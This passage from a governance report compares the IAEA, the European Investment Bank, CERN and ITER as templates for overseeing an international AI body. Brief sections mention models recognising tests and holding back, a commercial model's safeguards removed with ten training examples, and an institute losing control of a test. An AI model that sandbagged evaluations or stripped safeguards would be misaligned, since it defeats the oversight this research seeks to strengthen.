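| Subsidiarity: does each level of government have the right tasks? | Strong | The agency verifies, while states regulate their own plants |
| Resilience: does the system survive shocks? | Adequate | It outlasted North Korea's withdrawal and improved after missing Iraq's secret programme, but often detects breaches without ending them |

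Rost made all the ratings alone, on a scale adapted from his own earlier work, and he calls for independent analysts to repeat them. Some of the ratings could reasonably be different. For example, his standard for "strong" accountability includes demonstrated enforcement, yet he concedes that Iran faced consequences only after decades.

The accountability rating also concerns how well the agency holds states to account, not who oversees the agency itself, so it doesn't reflect the missing audit committee or the internal auditors' dependence on the Director General. An AI body could copy everything that earned the IAEA its "strong" rating and still have nobody to investigate its head.

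### Whether an AI agency would have anything to count

Rost mainly doubts that nuclear inspection is a good comparison for AI evaluation. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, and they do not need to be more intelligent than what they inspect. An AI evaluator can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting the model to use it. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because the evaluator may have prompted the model badly or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Rost cites evidence that models can recognise tests with up to 80% accuracy. In his view no institutional reform can fix this, because abilities cannot be physically counted.

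*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses across the whole economy, private companies lead its development, experts disagree about its dangers, and software is hard to detect.

Inspectors could instead count the specialised chips used to train AI models. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of these chips, which are physical, expensive and made by very few companies. Several proposals in Hatz's review treat chips much as nuclear inspectors treat enriched uranium. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, wants an international body that works like the IAEA but checks hardware. Chips would produce a tamper-resistant record of the kind of work they had done, which inspectors would examine. Gomes acknowledges that older chips lack this feature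 and that collecting such records on a large scale could threaten civil liberties.

Chips are still a less reliable guide to danger than plutonium. Physics sets a rough minimum for the material a bomb needs, but better methods keep reducing the computing power an AI model needs to reach a given ability, so an agency would have to keep lowering its threshold. Gomes also cites an American case in which one smuggling network shipped at least $160 million worth of restricted processors in about eight months. Some dangerous changes need hardly any computing power. Researchers he cites removed a commercial model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

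Counting nuclear material is less exact than the objection implies. A large reprocessing plant may separate 8 tonnes of plutonium in a year. If inspectors could measure that flow to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Before 1991 the IAEA also verified the material Iraq had declared while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. When the agency now concludes that a country has no undeclared material, it is judging from many incomplete clues. AI evaluators would make similar judgments, but without a firm count of declared material to start from.

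Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two things differ. Scholars also use nuclear history to learn what failed, to describe rivalries between states more precisely and to make ambitious proposals thinkable. If a nuclear policy would not work for AI, finding out why is still useful. This argument supports studying the IAEA more than it supports copying it.

The objection affects how an AI agency can check its own findings. If a state disputes a uranium result, another laboratory can measure a second part of the same sample. To recheck a finding that a company disputes, the agency will need to have kept the exact version of the model it tested, the questions and all the answers, and a second team must be able to repeat the test without knowing the first team's result. The agency would then be storing dangerous answers, and perhaps the model, for as long as the dispute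 lasts.

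## The European Investment Bank: a bank without a banking supervisor

The European Investment Bank (EIB) works much like a large commercial bank and has promised to follow most of the laws that bind commercial banks, although no banking supervisor can make it do so. It therefore follows rules that outsiders wrote, whereas the IAEA's founders required it to apply its own safety standards to its laboratories. An international AI body could likewise promise to follow the safety laws for AI companies.

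European governments founded the EIB in 1958, and the EU's 27 member states now own it. The bank, based in Luxembourg, sells bonds and lends the money to projects such as railways, power grids and factories, usually on better terms than private lenders offer. It had assets of €556 billion at the end of 2024. The member states have pledged €248.8 billion of capital but have paid in less than a tenth of it. If losses used up the bank's reserves, it could call on national budgets for the unpaid capital.

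### Why the European Central Bank stays out

Since 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area. It can inspect them, order them to hold more capital, fine them and reject a director it considers unfit. It has none of these powers over the EIB, which is larger than many of the banks the ECB supervises.

The EIB's Statute is a protocol to the EU treaties and forms part of them, as the European Investment Bank's *Statute of the Bank* explains. The Statute requires no banking licence and gives no outside banking supervisor a role. The EU's law on bank capital does not cover the EIB either.

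Governments supervise private banks partly to protect depositors and partly because taxpayers may have to rescue a bank whose shareholders kept the profits. The EIB takes no deposits, and its shareholders are the governments that would pay for its losses. In principle, those governments can protect themselves through their seats on its boards.

### Who checks whom inside the bank

The Board of Governors is the members' assembly, made up of one minister from each member state, usually the finance minister. It sets general lending policy. The Board of Directors supervises the bank and approves its loans. Each member state appoints one director, as does the European Commission. A risk committee of directors reviews the bank's risk policies and advises the full board.

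The European Investment Bank's ethics committee consists of four of the longest-serving directors and the chair of the Audit Committee, according to the bank's *Ethics and Compliance Committee 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The committee gives opinions on conflicts of interest, so directors judge their own colleagues.

The Management Committee, a president and eight vice-presidents, runs the bank. The president also chairs the Board of Directors, without a vote. EU law generally bars the chief executive of an ordinary bank from chairing the board that supervises management, but the EIB's Statute requires its president to chair the Board.

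A group chief risk officer heads the second line. The European Investment Bank's *Audit Committee Annual Reports for the year 2024* (2025) found that the bank had made progress in separating the lines for credit risk, the danger that borrowers do not repay. But risk staff still did some first-line work, such as helping to manage the bank's own cash and investments. The committee warned that this could prevent them from overseeing that work effectively.

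The European Investment Bank's internal audit function reports to both the president and the Audit Committee. The committee approves the function's annual plan and ordered two extra audits in 2024. The bank published a new internal audit charter in July 2026 and describes it as consistent with guidance from the Institute of Internal Auditors.

The Audit Committee has up to six members, all outside experts. The governors appoint them, and they report to the governors rather than to the managers or the Board of Directors. They choose the external auditor and meet its staff without managers present. At UNOPS, by contrast, the executive director appointed the audit committee and decided what it saw.

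The committee still depends on the governments. Under the European Investment Bank's *Rules of Procedure* (2023), its members are normally appointed by written vote, sometimes by tacit consent, so ministers may never discuss a candidate. The Statute does not guarantee the committee's independence, and the governors can dismiss a member by qualified majority. That is a fairly high bar, since it takes 18 governors whose countries hold 68% of the capital. Any two of Germany, France and Italy, with nearly 19% each, can block a dismissal.

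### How the bank chooses its rules

Article 12 of the Statute gives the Audit Committee the unusual duty of verifying that the bank's activities conform to "best banking practice", in addition to auditing its accounts. The phrase is vague, so in 2018 the governors approved the bank's *Best Banking Practice Guiding Principles* to define it.

Under these principles, the EIB follows the EU's banking laws and guidelines unless its own rulebook exempts it from a rule or adapts one. Managers propose these exceptions, and the Board of Directors adopts them after consulting the Audit Committee. For each exception, the bank must analyse its reasons and consequences and, where appropriate, adopt a substitute safeguard.

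Three considerations determine whether a rule applies:

- whether the bank does the kind of business that the rule covers;
- whether the rule is compatible with the EU treaties, the Statute and court rulings;
- whether the rule is compatible with the way the bank's governing bodies interpret its tasks.

The last of these gives the bank a lot of freedom. If a rule hinders a new kind of lending, the directors can conclude that the lending is part of the bank's mission and takes priority over the rule. The Audit Committee can object but cannot veto the decision.

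The largest exemptions concern loans to EU governments. The EIB holds no capital against these loans and records no expected losses on them, because it counts on governments to repay it before other creditors. There is some evidence that they would, since the EIB's Greek bonds escaped the cut when Greece reduced what it owed private bondholders in 2012. Ordinary banks also hold no capital against most loans to EU governments in those governments' own currencies, but the EIB's exemption also covers loans in other currencies.

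The EIB is also exempt from the rules for winding up a failing bank, because only a unanimous decision by its governors can close it. It must keep a recovery plan instead.

### A copy of the supervisor's review

Every year the ECB reviews each large bank it supervises and tells it what to fix. In 2019 the EIB's governors created an internal version of this review, which the Audit Committee runs with a small team of EIB staff. The EIB's *EIB Review and Evaluation Process Guiding Principles* (2021) adopts the four subjects that supervisors examine: the business model, governance and controls, risks to capital, and risks to liquidity (whether the bank can pay its bills on time).

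| | Large bank under the ECB | EIB |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews it | ECB and national supervisors | Audit Committee and a team of bank staff |
| Who appoints and removes the review team's head | The supervisor | The bank, after consulting the Audit Committee |
| Access to data | The supervisor can demand it | The committee was still asking for direct, immediate access in 2024 |
| Result | Binding measures, including extra capital | Recommendations to the governors |
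| Deadlines for repairs | The supervisor sets them | The bank sets its own |

The 2024 review, the third so far, found a solid capital position and an unchanged level of risk. It also found problems with climate-related risks, protection against cyberattacks and the controls behind bond sales. Many findings from the 2022 and 2023 reviews were still unresolved at the end of 2024. The Management Committee replied that it had sped up work on fixing the problems and had agreed on ways to give reviewers the data they needed.

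The Audit Committee also judges whether the EIB complies with the rulebook as a whole. For 2024 it found the bank "partially compliant", as it had the year before, and the bank faced no penalty for either year. Departments first assess themselves, the bank's general secretariat combines their answers, and the committee checks the result.

### How safe the bank looks

The usual measure of a bank's strength compares the capital that absorbs losses first with its loans and other assets, counting riskier ones more heavily:

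capital ratio = common equity tier 1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

In June 2024 the European Investment Bank reported €80.6 billion of this capital against €244.0 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 33.0%, up from 31.8% six months earlier. The ratio for EU banks in general was 16.3% at the end of 2025, according to Retail Banker International.

The EIB's exemptions raise its capital ratio, but they probably do not explain the gap. If a supervisor counted €100 billion of the bank's loans to governments at 20% of their value instead of zero, risk-weighted assets would rise to €264 billion and the ratio would fall to 30.5%, still almost twice the EU figure.

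However, the bank has been taking on more risk. Higher-risk lending on which it bears the losses itself grew from €1.8 billion in 2018 to €8.4 billion in 2022. Payments over 90 days late more than tripled in 2024 to €281 million, though that was only 0.06% of all loans. In March 2025 the Swedish battery maker Northvolt went bankrupt after the EIB had agreed to lend it about €943 million, according to the European Parliament's *Control of the financial activities of the European Investment Bank Group* (2026). The bank did not necessarily lose that full amount.

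That same month, member states, which are the bank's shareholders, raised the Statute's ceiling on loans and guarantees from 250% to 290% of its capital and reserves. An ordinary bank's shareholders cannot relax its legal limits. On the pledged capital alone, the change made room for about €100 billion more. The governments wanted it for reasons including defence and energy, and the bank invested a record €100 billion in 2025, as the European Parliament (2026) noted.

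### What outsiders can check

The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, can examine only the EIB operations that involve the EU budget, about a quarter of the total. A 2021 agreement gave it better access to documents on those operations, according to *EU auditors to have more access to EIB data*. National audit offices have no right to audit the EIB, even though their governments own it.

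Fraud investigators have broader powers over the bank. In 1999 the EIB decided that OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, could not investigate inside the bank. The Commission sued, and in 2003 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the decision. The bank's own investigators received 244 new allegations in 2024 and made 29 referrals to OLAF and 20 to the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes crimes against the EU budget. In November 2024 the prosecutors confirmed that they were investigating a former EIB president, who denied wrongdoing. The bank had lifted his immunity at the prosecutors' request. At UNOPS, by contrast, nobody investigated the deputy director for more than two years after the first complaint.

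EU courts can also review some of the bank's decisions. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, asked the EIB to reconsider its financing of a biomass power plant in Spain. The bank refused, and ClientEarth sued, winning in 2021 and again on appeal in 2023. By contrast, the villagers in Gujarat who sued the International Finance Corporation over a power plant never got a ruling on what it had done.

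People with a complaint go first to the bank's own complaints office, whose findings managers review and approve. They can then go to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration but can only recommend a remedy. The Ombudsman has pressed the bank over managers who leave for companies it finances. Parliament cited reports of five such cases since 2019, including a vice-president who allegedly joined the board of an organisation whose EIB loan he had signed. The bank now makes departing managers wait 24 months. Parliament also cited a leaked internal audit that rated the bank's conflict-of-interest rules as "needing significant improvement". Internal audit, the bank's third line, had found the problem, but outsiders learned of it only through the leak.

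Credit-rating agencies also influence the EIB, which needs its AAA rating to borrow, and therefore lend, at low interest rates. Morningstar DBRS kept the rating in 2026 but warned that it could come under pressure if the bank's risks or capital worsened substantially, or if Germany's credit weakened, according to Traders Union's *European Investment Bank keeps AAA rating with stable trend*. But agencies assess whether bondholders will be repaid, and bondholders would still be repaid if governments used taxpayers' money to cover a large loss.

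Luxembourg's central bank checks every year whether the EIB can meet its payments. The EIB accepts this because it wants access to the ECB's lending to banks.

### The dispute over outside supervision

The argument over the bank's supervision intensified when Britain left the EU and the other members had to replace its €39.2 billion share of the capital. Austria, the Netherlands, Sweden and others demanded better oversight in return, and the bank reportedly agreed to discuss ECB supervision (GlobalCapital's *ECB oversight of the EIB makes little sense*). The governments settled for reforms that included the internal review.

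*European Investment Bank Strengthening the supervisory and control framework* (2024), by the Austrian Court of Audit and the German Federal Court of Auditors, concluded that the internal review cannot replace a supervisor. Reviewers depend on the bank for their income, the bank decides what information they get, and they cannot order the bank to act. The report also criticised the review for leaving out liquidity, although the Audit Committee now lists liquidity among its subjects. The two offices proposed that the member states agree to voluntary supervision by the ECB and sign an agreement with it, which might avoid changing the treaties.

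Their report also described a problem that a banking supervisor would probably miss. In early 2022 the directors approved €120 million for a new European Commission conference centre. The Commission would have built it without the loan, but the Statute reserves the bank's money for investments that need its help. The loan was probably very safe, so a supervisor concerned with losses would have had little reason to object. Finding this kind of problem takes a public auditor who checks whether the money served its purpose.

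In September 2025 the Contact Committee of the Supreme Audit Institutions of the EU called for national audit offices to help fill that gap in its *Statement on the external public audit of the EIB*. The European Parliament went further in April 2026 and called for a treaty change to give the European Court of Auditors access to all EIB operations. The resolution passed by 377 votes to 254, according to Parliament's record of the vote. In earlier years Parliament had also asked for the ECB to supervise the EIB, according to a summary on Parltrack.

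The bank's case is that, unlike commercial banks, it has a public mission, does not aim for profit and raises its money from professional investors. GlobalCapital, a financial news service, added that finance ministers already govern the bank, that it publishes lists of its projects, and that ECB supervision had not kept other banks out of trouble. Some bankers feared that ECB limits on borrowing would force the EIB to raise less money, according to GlobalCapital's *EIB 'could be forced to reduce funding levels' under ECB supervision*.

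The bankers' fear seems exaggerated. EU law requires a bank's capital to equal at least 3% of its total exposure. At the end of 2024, the EIB had €84 billion of capital against €556 billion of assets, or 15%. It would remain far above the minimum even counting loans it has promised but not yet paid out.

The point about finance ministers is stronger, but ministers have mixed motives. They share the bank's losses, but they also want it to lend in their own countries, while a supervisor would have no projects of its own to finance. Ministers also don't always keep their parliaments informed. Germany's government agreed to add €7.5 billion to its share of the capital after Brexit, and the Bundestag found out only after the government had approved the increase at the bank.

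ECB supervision would probably not change the EIB's capital much. It would help most with the fixes that the Audit Committee keeps requesting, such as separating risk staff from the work they check, because a supervisor could set deadlines and enforce them.

### What a self-chosen rulebook is worth

External rules give reviewers a definite standard to check a bank against. Without them, managers would take "best banking practice" to mean whatever they believed they were already doing. Lawmakers also update the rules as they learn from failures at other banks. Similar institutions also use external rules. For example, the Council of Europe Development Bank's *Risk Management Disclosure Report 2025* (2026) measures the bank against EU capital rules and a stricter minimum of its own.

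The weaknesses lie in who controls the exceptions and what happens after a breach, because the EIB writes its own exceptions, sets its own deadlines and employs the people who review it. Better experts would not solve this. Edouard Fernandez-Bollo, an observer on the EIB's Audit Committee in late 2025, used to sit on the ECB's Supervisory Board, but his role at the EIB gave him no supervisory powers.

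An international AI body could start from the EIB's default and follow the safety rules for companies unless it publishes an exception with reasons. For example, the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days. An AI body could adopt the same deadline, but it would need an outside authority willing to receive its reports. If the reports went only to its own executive head, the rule would lose most of its purpose.

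Some exceptions would be unavoidable, such as letting testers switch off a model's safeguards on isolated computers. An independent audit committee should have to approve each exception, not just give an opinion on it. The body would also need rules that no company has, such as rules for keeping rival developers' secrets separate.

Testing compliance is harder. A committee that answers to the members' assembly could hire outside security and safety specialists with a protected budget. They would need direct access to logs and computers, and the right to publish a summary of their findings. Like the body's head, they should serve a single fixed term. KPMG, by contrast, will have audited the EIB for 18 years when its contract ends in 2027. If the body missed the specialists' deadline for fixing a serious problem, it would have to stop the kind of test involved until they confirmed the fix.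 Specialists can be wrong, so the body should be able to appeal to the committee and get an answer within days.

Member states could most easily insist on this before paying in their money, as the EIB's owners could have done over Brexit. AI companies would also have leverage. Luxembourg's central bank can check the EIB because the EIB wants access to central bank money, and a testing body will want access to unreleased models just as much. The companies could refuse to hand over a model's weights until outside specialists had confirmed that the body met the same security rules they must follow.

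## CERN and ITER: safety regulation inside two international laboratories

The EIB follows rules that outsiders wrote, but no outsider can enforce them. Governments are stricter with laboratories that handle radiation, because an accident could harm people living nearby. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, writes its own safety rules and asks its host states, France and Switzerland, to confirm that the rules protect people as well as national law would. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in southern France, accepted French nuclear law. It needs the French regulator's approval before it can join the main parts of its reactor, and the regulator refused to give it in 2022.

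### Who can stop work at CERN

European governments founded CERN in 1954 to build machines that no single country could afford. Its accelerators drive particles around underground rings and collide them. The beams produce radiation and leave some equipment radioactive, and staff also work with high voltages and liquid helium.

CERN's Council, on which every member state sits, supervises the laboratory directly rather than through a smaller board. Each state sends two delegates, one for the government and one for the country's scientists, but casts a single vote, according to the British think tank Chatham House. Most decisions need a simple majority. A Standing Advisory Committee on Audits advises the Council, and a member state's national audit office examines the accounts. These auditors can assess CERN's spending but not the safety of its equipment.

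CERN's health and safety unit drafts safety rules, advises project teams and inspects their work. A large project starts with a written safety agreement. The template, CERN's *Launch Safety Agreement*, takes its requirements from CERN's rules, or from European rules where CERN has none. The unit can step in when work puts people in immediate danger, and the most hazardous projects need its clearance before they start up.

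The unit's head reports to the Director-General, who has overall responsibility for safety. If the unit and an accelerator's managers disagree, the Director-General makes the final decision within CERN, as at the IAEA's laboratories. But the unit also represents CERN in regular meetings with the French and Swiss regulators, so a Director-General who overruled it could expect awkward questions from them.

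CERN has a strong reason to be careful because an accident there usually wrecks its own equipment first. In September 2008, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets in its largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, let tonnes of helium escape into the tunnel. Nobody was hurt, but the machine stood idle for more than a year. An AI laboratory has less reason to police itself, because if a thief copied one of its models, the laboratory would still have a working copy and other people would suffer the damage.

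### The agreement with France and Switzerland

The collider's tunnel crosses the border between France and Switzerland. Until 2011 CERN had separate safety agreements with each country, so different rules applied to the same machine on each side of the border. *Licensing procedure for LHC* (Roy, 2007), a set of slides by a CERN staff member, described the Swiss regulators as usually "more pragmatic and less doctrinal" than the French.

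CERN negotiated a single agreement with the regulators of both its host countries. Two-thirds of the member states on CERN's Council had to approve the draft, so countries other than the hosts had a say in how the hosts would supervise the laboratory (CERN, 2010). The three parties signed the agreement in November 2010, and it took effect on 16 September 2011, according to ASN's *Protection against ionising radiation and the safety of CERN's facilities* (2011). ASN, the French nuclear regulator, merged with its technical advisers in 2025 and is now called ASNR.

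CERN still writes the rules, and the two regulators then certify in writing that the rules give guarantees equivalent to those of national law. The rules need not match the wording of national law, and the regulators must take CERN's operating needs into account. The three parties meet at least twice a year. For a new machine, CERN submits an impact study and a preliminary safety file at the design stage, and a full safety file before start-up. The agreement does not expressly require CERN to wait for the regulators to certify that file before starting the machine.

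The regulators agree a programme of site visits with CERN each year, and can ask for more if something happens. After each visit they write a letter, and CERN must respond. CERN must also report significant events to them immediately. National authorities directly control a few matters. They issue the permits CERN needs to import or export radioactive material, and they accredit the service that measures staff radiation doses. The results go into French and Swiss national registers, so CERN could not hide a rise in its workers' doses for long.

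The agreement gives the regulators no power to fine CERN or close a machine. Under older agreements, France and Switzerland keep the right to take appropriate measures for their own security, which may include "requesting CERN to suspend the operation of its Facilities". A request is weaker than an order, but CERN could hardly ignore one from the countries that supply its electricity and let its staff cross the border.

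When the parties disagree about what the agreement means, they first try to settle the matter among themselves. If that fails, the president of the CERN Council may mediate or take it to the Council. As a last resort, a single arbitrator decides the dispute under rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. This protects CERN if a host misreads the agreement, and it protects the hosts if the Council sides with its own laboratory. But arbitration can take many months, and the agreement does not specify whether the disputed machine may run in the meantime.

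### How ITER became a French nuclear installation

ITER's seven members are China, the European Union (through its nuclear arm, Euratom), India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Europe pays 45.6% of the construction cost and the others about 9.1% each, mostly by making parts and shipping them to the site. The reactor will heat two forms of hydrogen to over 100 million degrees so that their nuclei fuse. One form, tritium, is radioactive, and the reaction releases neutrons that make the machine radioactive too.

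Under Article 14 of its 2006 founding agreement, ITER must obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation, licensing, workplace safety, the environment and sabotage. A separate agreement with France sets out its immunities in other areas, which are much like those of other international organisations. The ITER Organization explains that France needed its own agreement because Euratom, not France, is the member. The founders therefore gave up part of the usual immunity in the fields where an accident could harm people nearby.

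ITER applied for a licence in 2010, and after a public inquiry the French government authorised it by decree on 9 November 2012. It legally became basic nuclear installation number 174, and the organisation became answerable to the French state for the reactor's design, construction and operation. ITER must also publish an annual safety report, on which a local commission comments.

The ITER Organization's latest safety report, *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026), describes internal and external checks. ITER's nuclear safety section is independent of the design and construction teams and is part of a department that reports directly to the Director-General. The department's inspectors carried out 14 inspections at ITER and its suppliers in 2025. The French regulator inspected the site five times and publishes its letters to ITER. In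 December, the regulator's inspectors looked into a suspected fraud that ITER had detected in the manufacture of supports important for safety.

ASNR, the outside regulator, was more critical of ITER than ITER's own inspectors were. The inspectors found that ITER's teams were meeting safety requirements satisfactorily overall, with some weaknesses in tracing work and supervising contractors. ASNR concluded that ITER had not finished reorganising its safety staff and was not paying enough attention to the effects of its many design changes.

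### The refusal of January 2022

The core of the reactor is a ring-shaped steel chamber, the vacuum vessel, which ITER assembles from nine sectors, each with its own magnets. Welds between the sectors would be extremely difficult to undo, so in November 2013 the regulator set a hold point, which barred ITER from starting to assemble the reactor without the regulator's consent. ITER applied for that consent in February 2021.

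ASN (2022) refused it in a letter of 25 January. Some of its reasons concerned radiation. ITER expected the machine to produce more neutrons than its design limit, and its radiation maps of the buildings did not show that workers in neighbouring rooms would be safe. ITER had not properly accounted for materials becoming more radioactive over the years, and it had not finished designing the shields. It had also reported large uncertainties about how much radioactive material an accident could release.

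Other reasons concerned the weight of the shields. The whole machine stands on a concrete slab, which rests on bearings designed to absorb earthquakes. ITER's calculations for the slab left out recent design changes, some combinations of loads and the most severe earthquake it had to consider. They also left out existing damage to the slab, which had come away from some of its bearings.

Finally, the first two sectors to arrive were the wrong shape, so the planned methods for welding them and checking the welds might not work.

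The radiation and weight problems were linked, because thicker shields would protect workers but add weight to the slab. The regulator asked ITER to review the whole design, preferably with outside experts, before it applied again. If ITER found that it could not fully protect workers and also limit the load, the regulator asked it to explain how it would deal with the conflict. The regulator also urged ITER to avoid any work on the misshapen sectors that would be hard to reverse.

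Perrier (2022), the head of ITER's safety department, wrote in *Tokamak assembly hold point* that hold points were a customary part of building any nuclear plant and that the refusal had not affected the schedule so far. He described this hold point as a ban on welding the first two sectors together, a step ITER considered irreversible. His staff hoped to give the regulator the main answers by the middle of 2022. In May 2022 ITER lowered the first sector into the reactor pit without welding it to anything.

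The next year ITER lifted the sector out again for repairs, ASN reported. By then corrosion had also cracked pipes that cool the vessel's heat shields, a problem the regulator's letter had not mentioned. ITER decided to replace about 23 kilometres of them, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*. Removing the sector would have been far harder if ITER had already welded it to its neighbour. The regulator deserves only part of the credit, since Perrier's account implies that welding was still many months away, but the hold point meant that nobody at ITER could decide to weld sooner.

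### What the refusal cost

The hold point is still in force nearly five years later. ITER planned to apply again in 2026, and meanwhile it has been lowering repaired sectors into the pit faster than planned. It placed the seventh on 25–26 November 2026 and expects to place the last two by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). Welding is the next big job on the vessel after that, so the regulator's timetable will soon matter more to ITER than at any time since 2022.

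Under ITER's 2024 plan, experiments start in 2034 and the reactor first burns tritium in 2039, four years later than in the 2016 plan, according to the Ukrainian channel 24 Kanal's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. Sözcü reports about €5 billion in extra costs, which it attributes to technical faults and defective parts.

The regulator should not be blamed for this cost. ASN had already recorded in its report on 2021 that ITER would miss its target of a first experiment in 2025, and the pandemic had disrupted work. Correcting the edges of the sectors took three years, and ITER would have had to do it under any regulator because its welding robots could not have joined the uncorrected edges properly. The refusal may have added some months of analysis, but ITER has published no separate figure for this.

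ITER now also plans to demonstrate the reactor's safety in stages, using what it learns in one phase to support the case for the next. ASN thought this suited an experiment, but warned of the commercial risk that ITER could spend billions completing one stage and then find that it cannot show the next to be safe. An AI laboratory would face the same risk, because researchers often cannot predict what a larger model will be able to do until they have trained it. Its members would need to accept in advance that they might pay for a training run and then not be allowed to use the resulting model.

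### The assessment that ITER's Council kept to itself

The regulator checks whether the reactor is safe, while ITER's Council, on which the seven members sit, is responsible for whether the organisation is well run. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) requires the Council to commission an independent assessment of ITER's management every two years, separate from the audit of its accounts.

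William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led the 2013 assessment of ITER. "The project is in a malaise and could drift out of control," his team warned, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*. The team made 11 recommendations, including that the Council replace the Director-General, Osamu Motojima, and that ITER cut the number of senior managers by half or more. It also wanted a realistic schedule, less bureaucracy and a proper nuclear safety culture.

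Some of the blame fell on the member states. They had reserved key technical posts for particular nationalities, and the assessors wanted ITER to appoint the best-qualified people instead, a Senate source told Physics Today for *US taking a hard look at its involvement in ITER*. The Council needed to find leaders with experience of large projects and bring in industry consultants to assess the project's culture, according to the American group Fusion Power Associates. The need for this advice suggests that the Council had not been supervising the project closely.

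The Council accepted the conclusions at a special meeting on 13 February 2014. It then restricted the report to its own members and a few senior managers, *Science* (2014) reported. The Council's chair, Robert Iotti, said that if people unfamiliar with the ITER agreement read it, "the project could be interpreted as a major failure". He had reason to worry, because some in the US Congress wanted to pull out of ITER, and losing a member would have hurt the project more than any manager could. But those politicians were deciding whether to spend public money, and the report was the best evidence they could have had. The executive summary leaked anyway, to the *New Yorker*, about two weeks after the meeting, so the secrecy achieved little and made the report look worse.

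The assessment led to change. Motojima said he agreed with the recommendations, and Bernard Bigot replaced him in 2015. The next year, 14 outside reviewers whom the Council had asked to check ITER's new schedule and costs praised Bigot's leadership, according to Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats*. It is hard to tell how much of this the Council would have done without the leak and the pressure from Congress.

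The French regulator, by contrast, publishes its letters after inspections, so the public can read its criticisms whether or not the Council agrees. ITER has been open about a slab that came away from its bearings but secretive about poor management, because French law covers only the first. The safety and management problems are connected, since the 2013 assessors had asked for a stronger safety culture nine years before the regulator found gaps in ITER's safety case.

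### What a host's regulator is worth

| | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety rules | CERN, and both host states certify them | France |
| Permission for a new machine | Host regulators review the safety file | Government decree, then the regulator's consent at each hold point |
| Inspections | Visits on an agreed programme, with extra ones if needed | The regulator's own inspections, with published letters |
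| Who can order a stop | CERN's management; a host state can request one | The French regulator |
| If the two sides disagree | Council president, then an arbitrator | ITER improves its case and applies again |

ITER's arrangement gives outsiders more power. CERN and the IAEA do not need an outside body's consent before the riskiest step, whereas ITER's management could not have approved its own safety case in 2022 even if all seven members had wanted it to. The regulator also had technical advisers who could follow the calculations, and decades of experience with French reactors.

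That experience did not always fit ITER. French rules classed ITER's vessel as nuclear pressure equipment, a category meant for reactors that boil or pressurise water, but the water pressure in ITER's vessel is negligible and the main strain comes from magnetic forces. The regulator exempted the vessel only in April 2026, after ITER's partners had built nearly all of it (Nuclear News, *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation*, 2026). ITER's Council expects the exemption to save time and money (ITER Organization, *38th ITER Council Meeting*, 2026). A regulator that knows a neighbouring field well can still ask the wrong questions, and the people it regulates may spend years explaining why those questions don't apply.

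The agreement gives CERN rules that fit its machines, and two host states are less likely than one to press it for national reasons. But it also makes CERN's safety depend more on good relations with those states. The agreement has worked among three parties that trust each other and want the same thing. No host has yet demanded a shutdown that CERN refused, so it is unclear how such a dispute would end.

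There is little sign that France has used safety law to bully ITER's other members, which is the fear about having a host country regulate the project. The objections in the 2022 letter were about neutrons, concrete and welds, and any qualified engineer could check them. Russia also keeps its role in ITER even though the EU has imposed sanctions on it, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). But France had strong reasons to behave well, because Europe pays for almost half of the reactor and French firms work on it.

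### An AI laboratory in a leading AI state

If 20 countries set up a laboratory to study dangerous AI models in the United States or China, where the chips, the electricity and many of the best researchers are, the host would control the power supply, the visas and perhaps the export of chips. Chatham House argues that CERN's system of one vote per state would stop any member from abusing its position, but equal votes in the council would not limit the host's control over these resources.

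The host of an international AI laboratory would also have a commercial motive to delay its work. France has no national reactor competing with ITER, but the host's own companies would be competing with those of other members, and perhaps with the laboratory itself. An inspector who reviewed the safety of a training run would learn how the laboratory trains its models. A refusal to approve the run could reflect a real safety concern, or it could be meant to give a domestic company six months to catch up. ITER can survive a five-year hold point because nobody else will have built the same reactor by then, but most AI research would be worthless after such a wait.

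The host country may not have a competent regulator, either. France has licensed reactors for decades, but no country has comparable experience licensing AI laboratories. Britain's AI Security Institute knows the field but has no regulatory powers, and it lost control of its own test in July 2026. An inexperienced regulator might approve a dangerous experiment, or block a harmless one because its staff did not understand it.

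Refusing all host regulation would not solve this, because the host would still control the electricity and could cut it off without giving a reason. Formal regulatory powers, with written reasons and a right of appeal, would at least let the other members see any abuse.

The founders could divide safety regulation by subject. For fire, buildings, electricity and dangerous pathogens, where the host's regulators have expertise, the laboratory would obey local law, as ITER does. For hazards specific to AI, it would write its own rules, as CERN does. Two authorities would certify these rules, one from the host and one that the other members choose from a different country. Both authorities would also have to consent at each hold point, for example before the laboratory trains a model above a set size or switches off its safeguards.

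This would give either authority a veto, so the treaty would have to limit how long a refusal lasts. An authority that refused would send its reasons in writing within two weeks. Three experts, appointed in advance, would then have 30 days to uphold or overturn the refusal, and the work would stay stopped until they ruled. An unjustified refusal would delay the laboratory by about six weeks. That is a long time in this field, but an escaped model cannot be retrieved as a sector of ITER's vessel can. The inspectors would read sensitive files on site without taking copies, and could not work for an AI company for some years afterwards.

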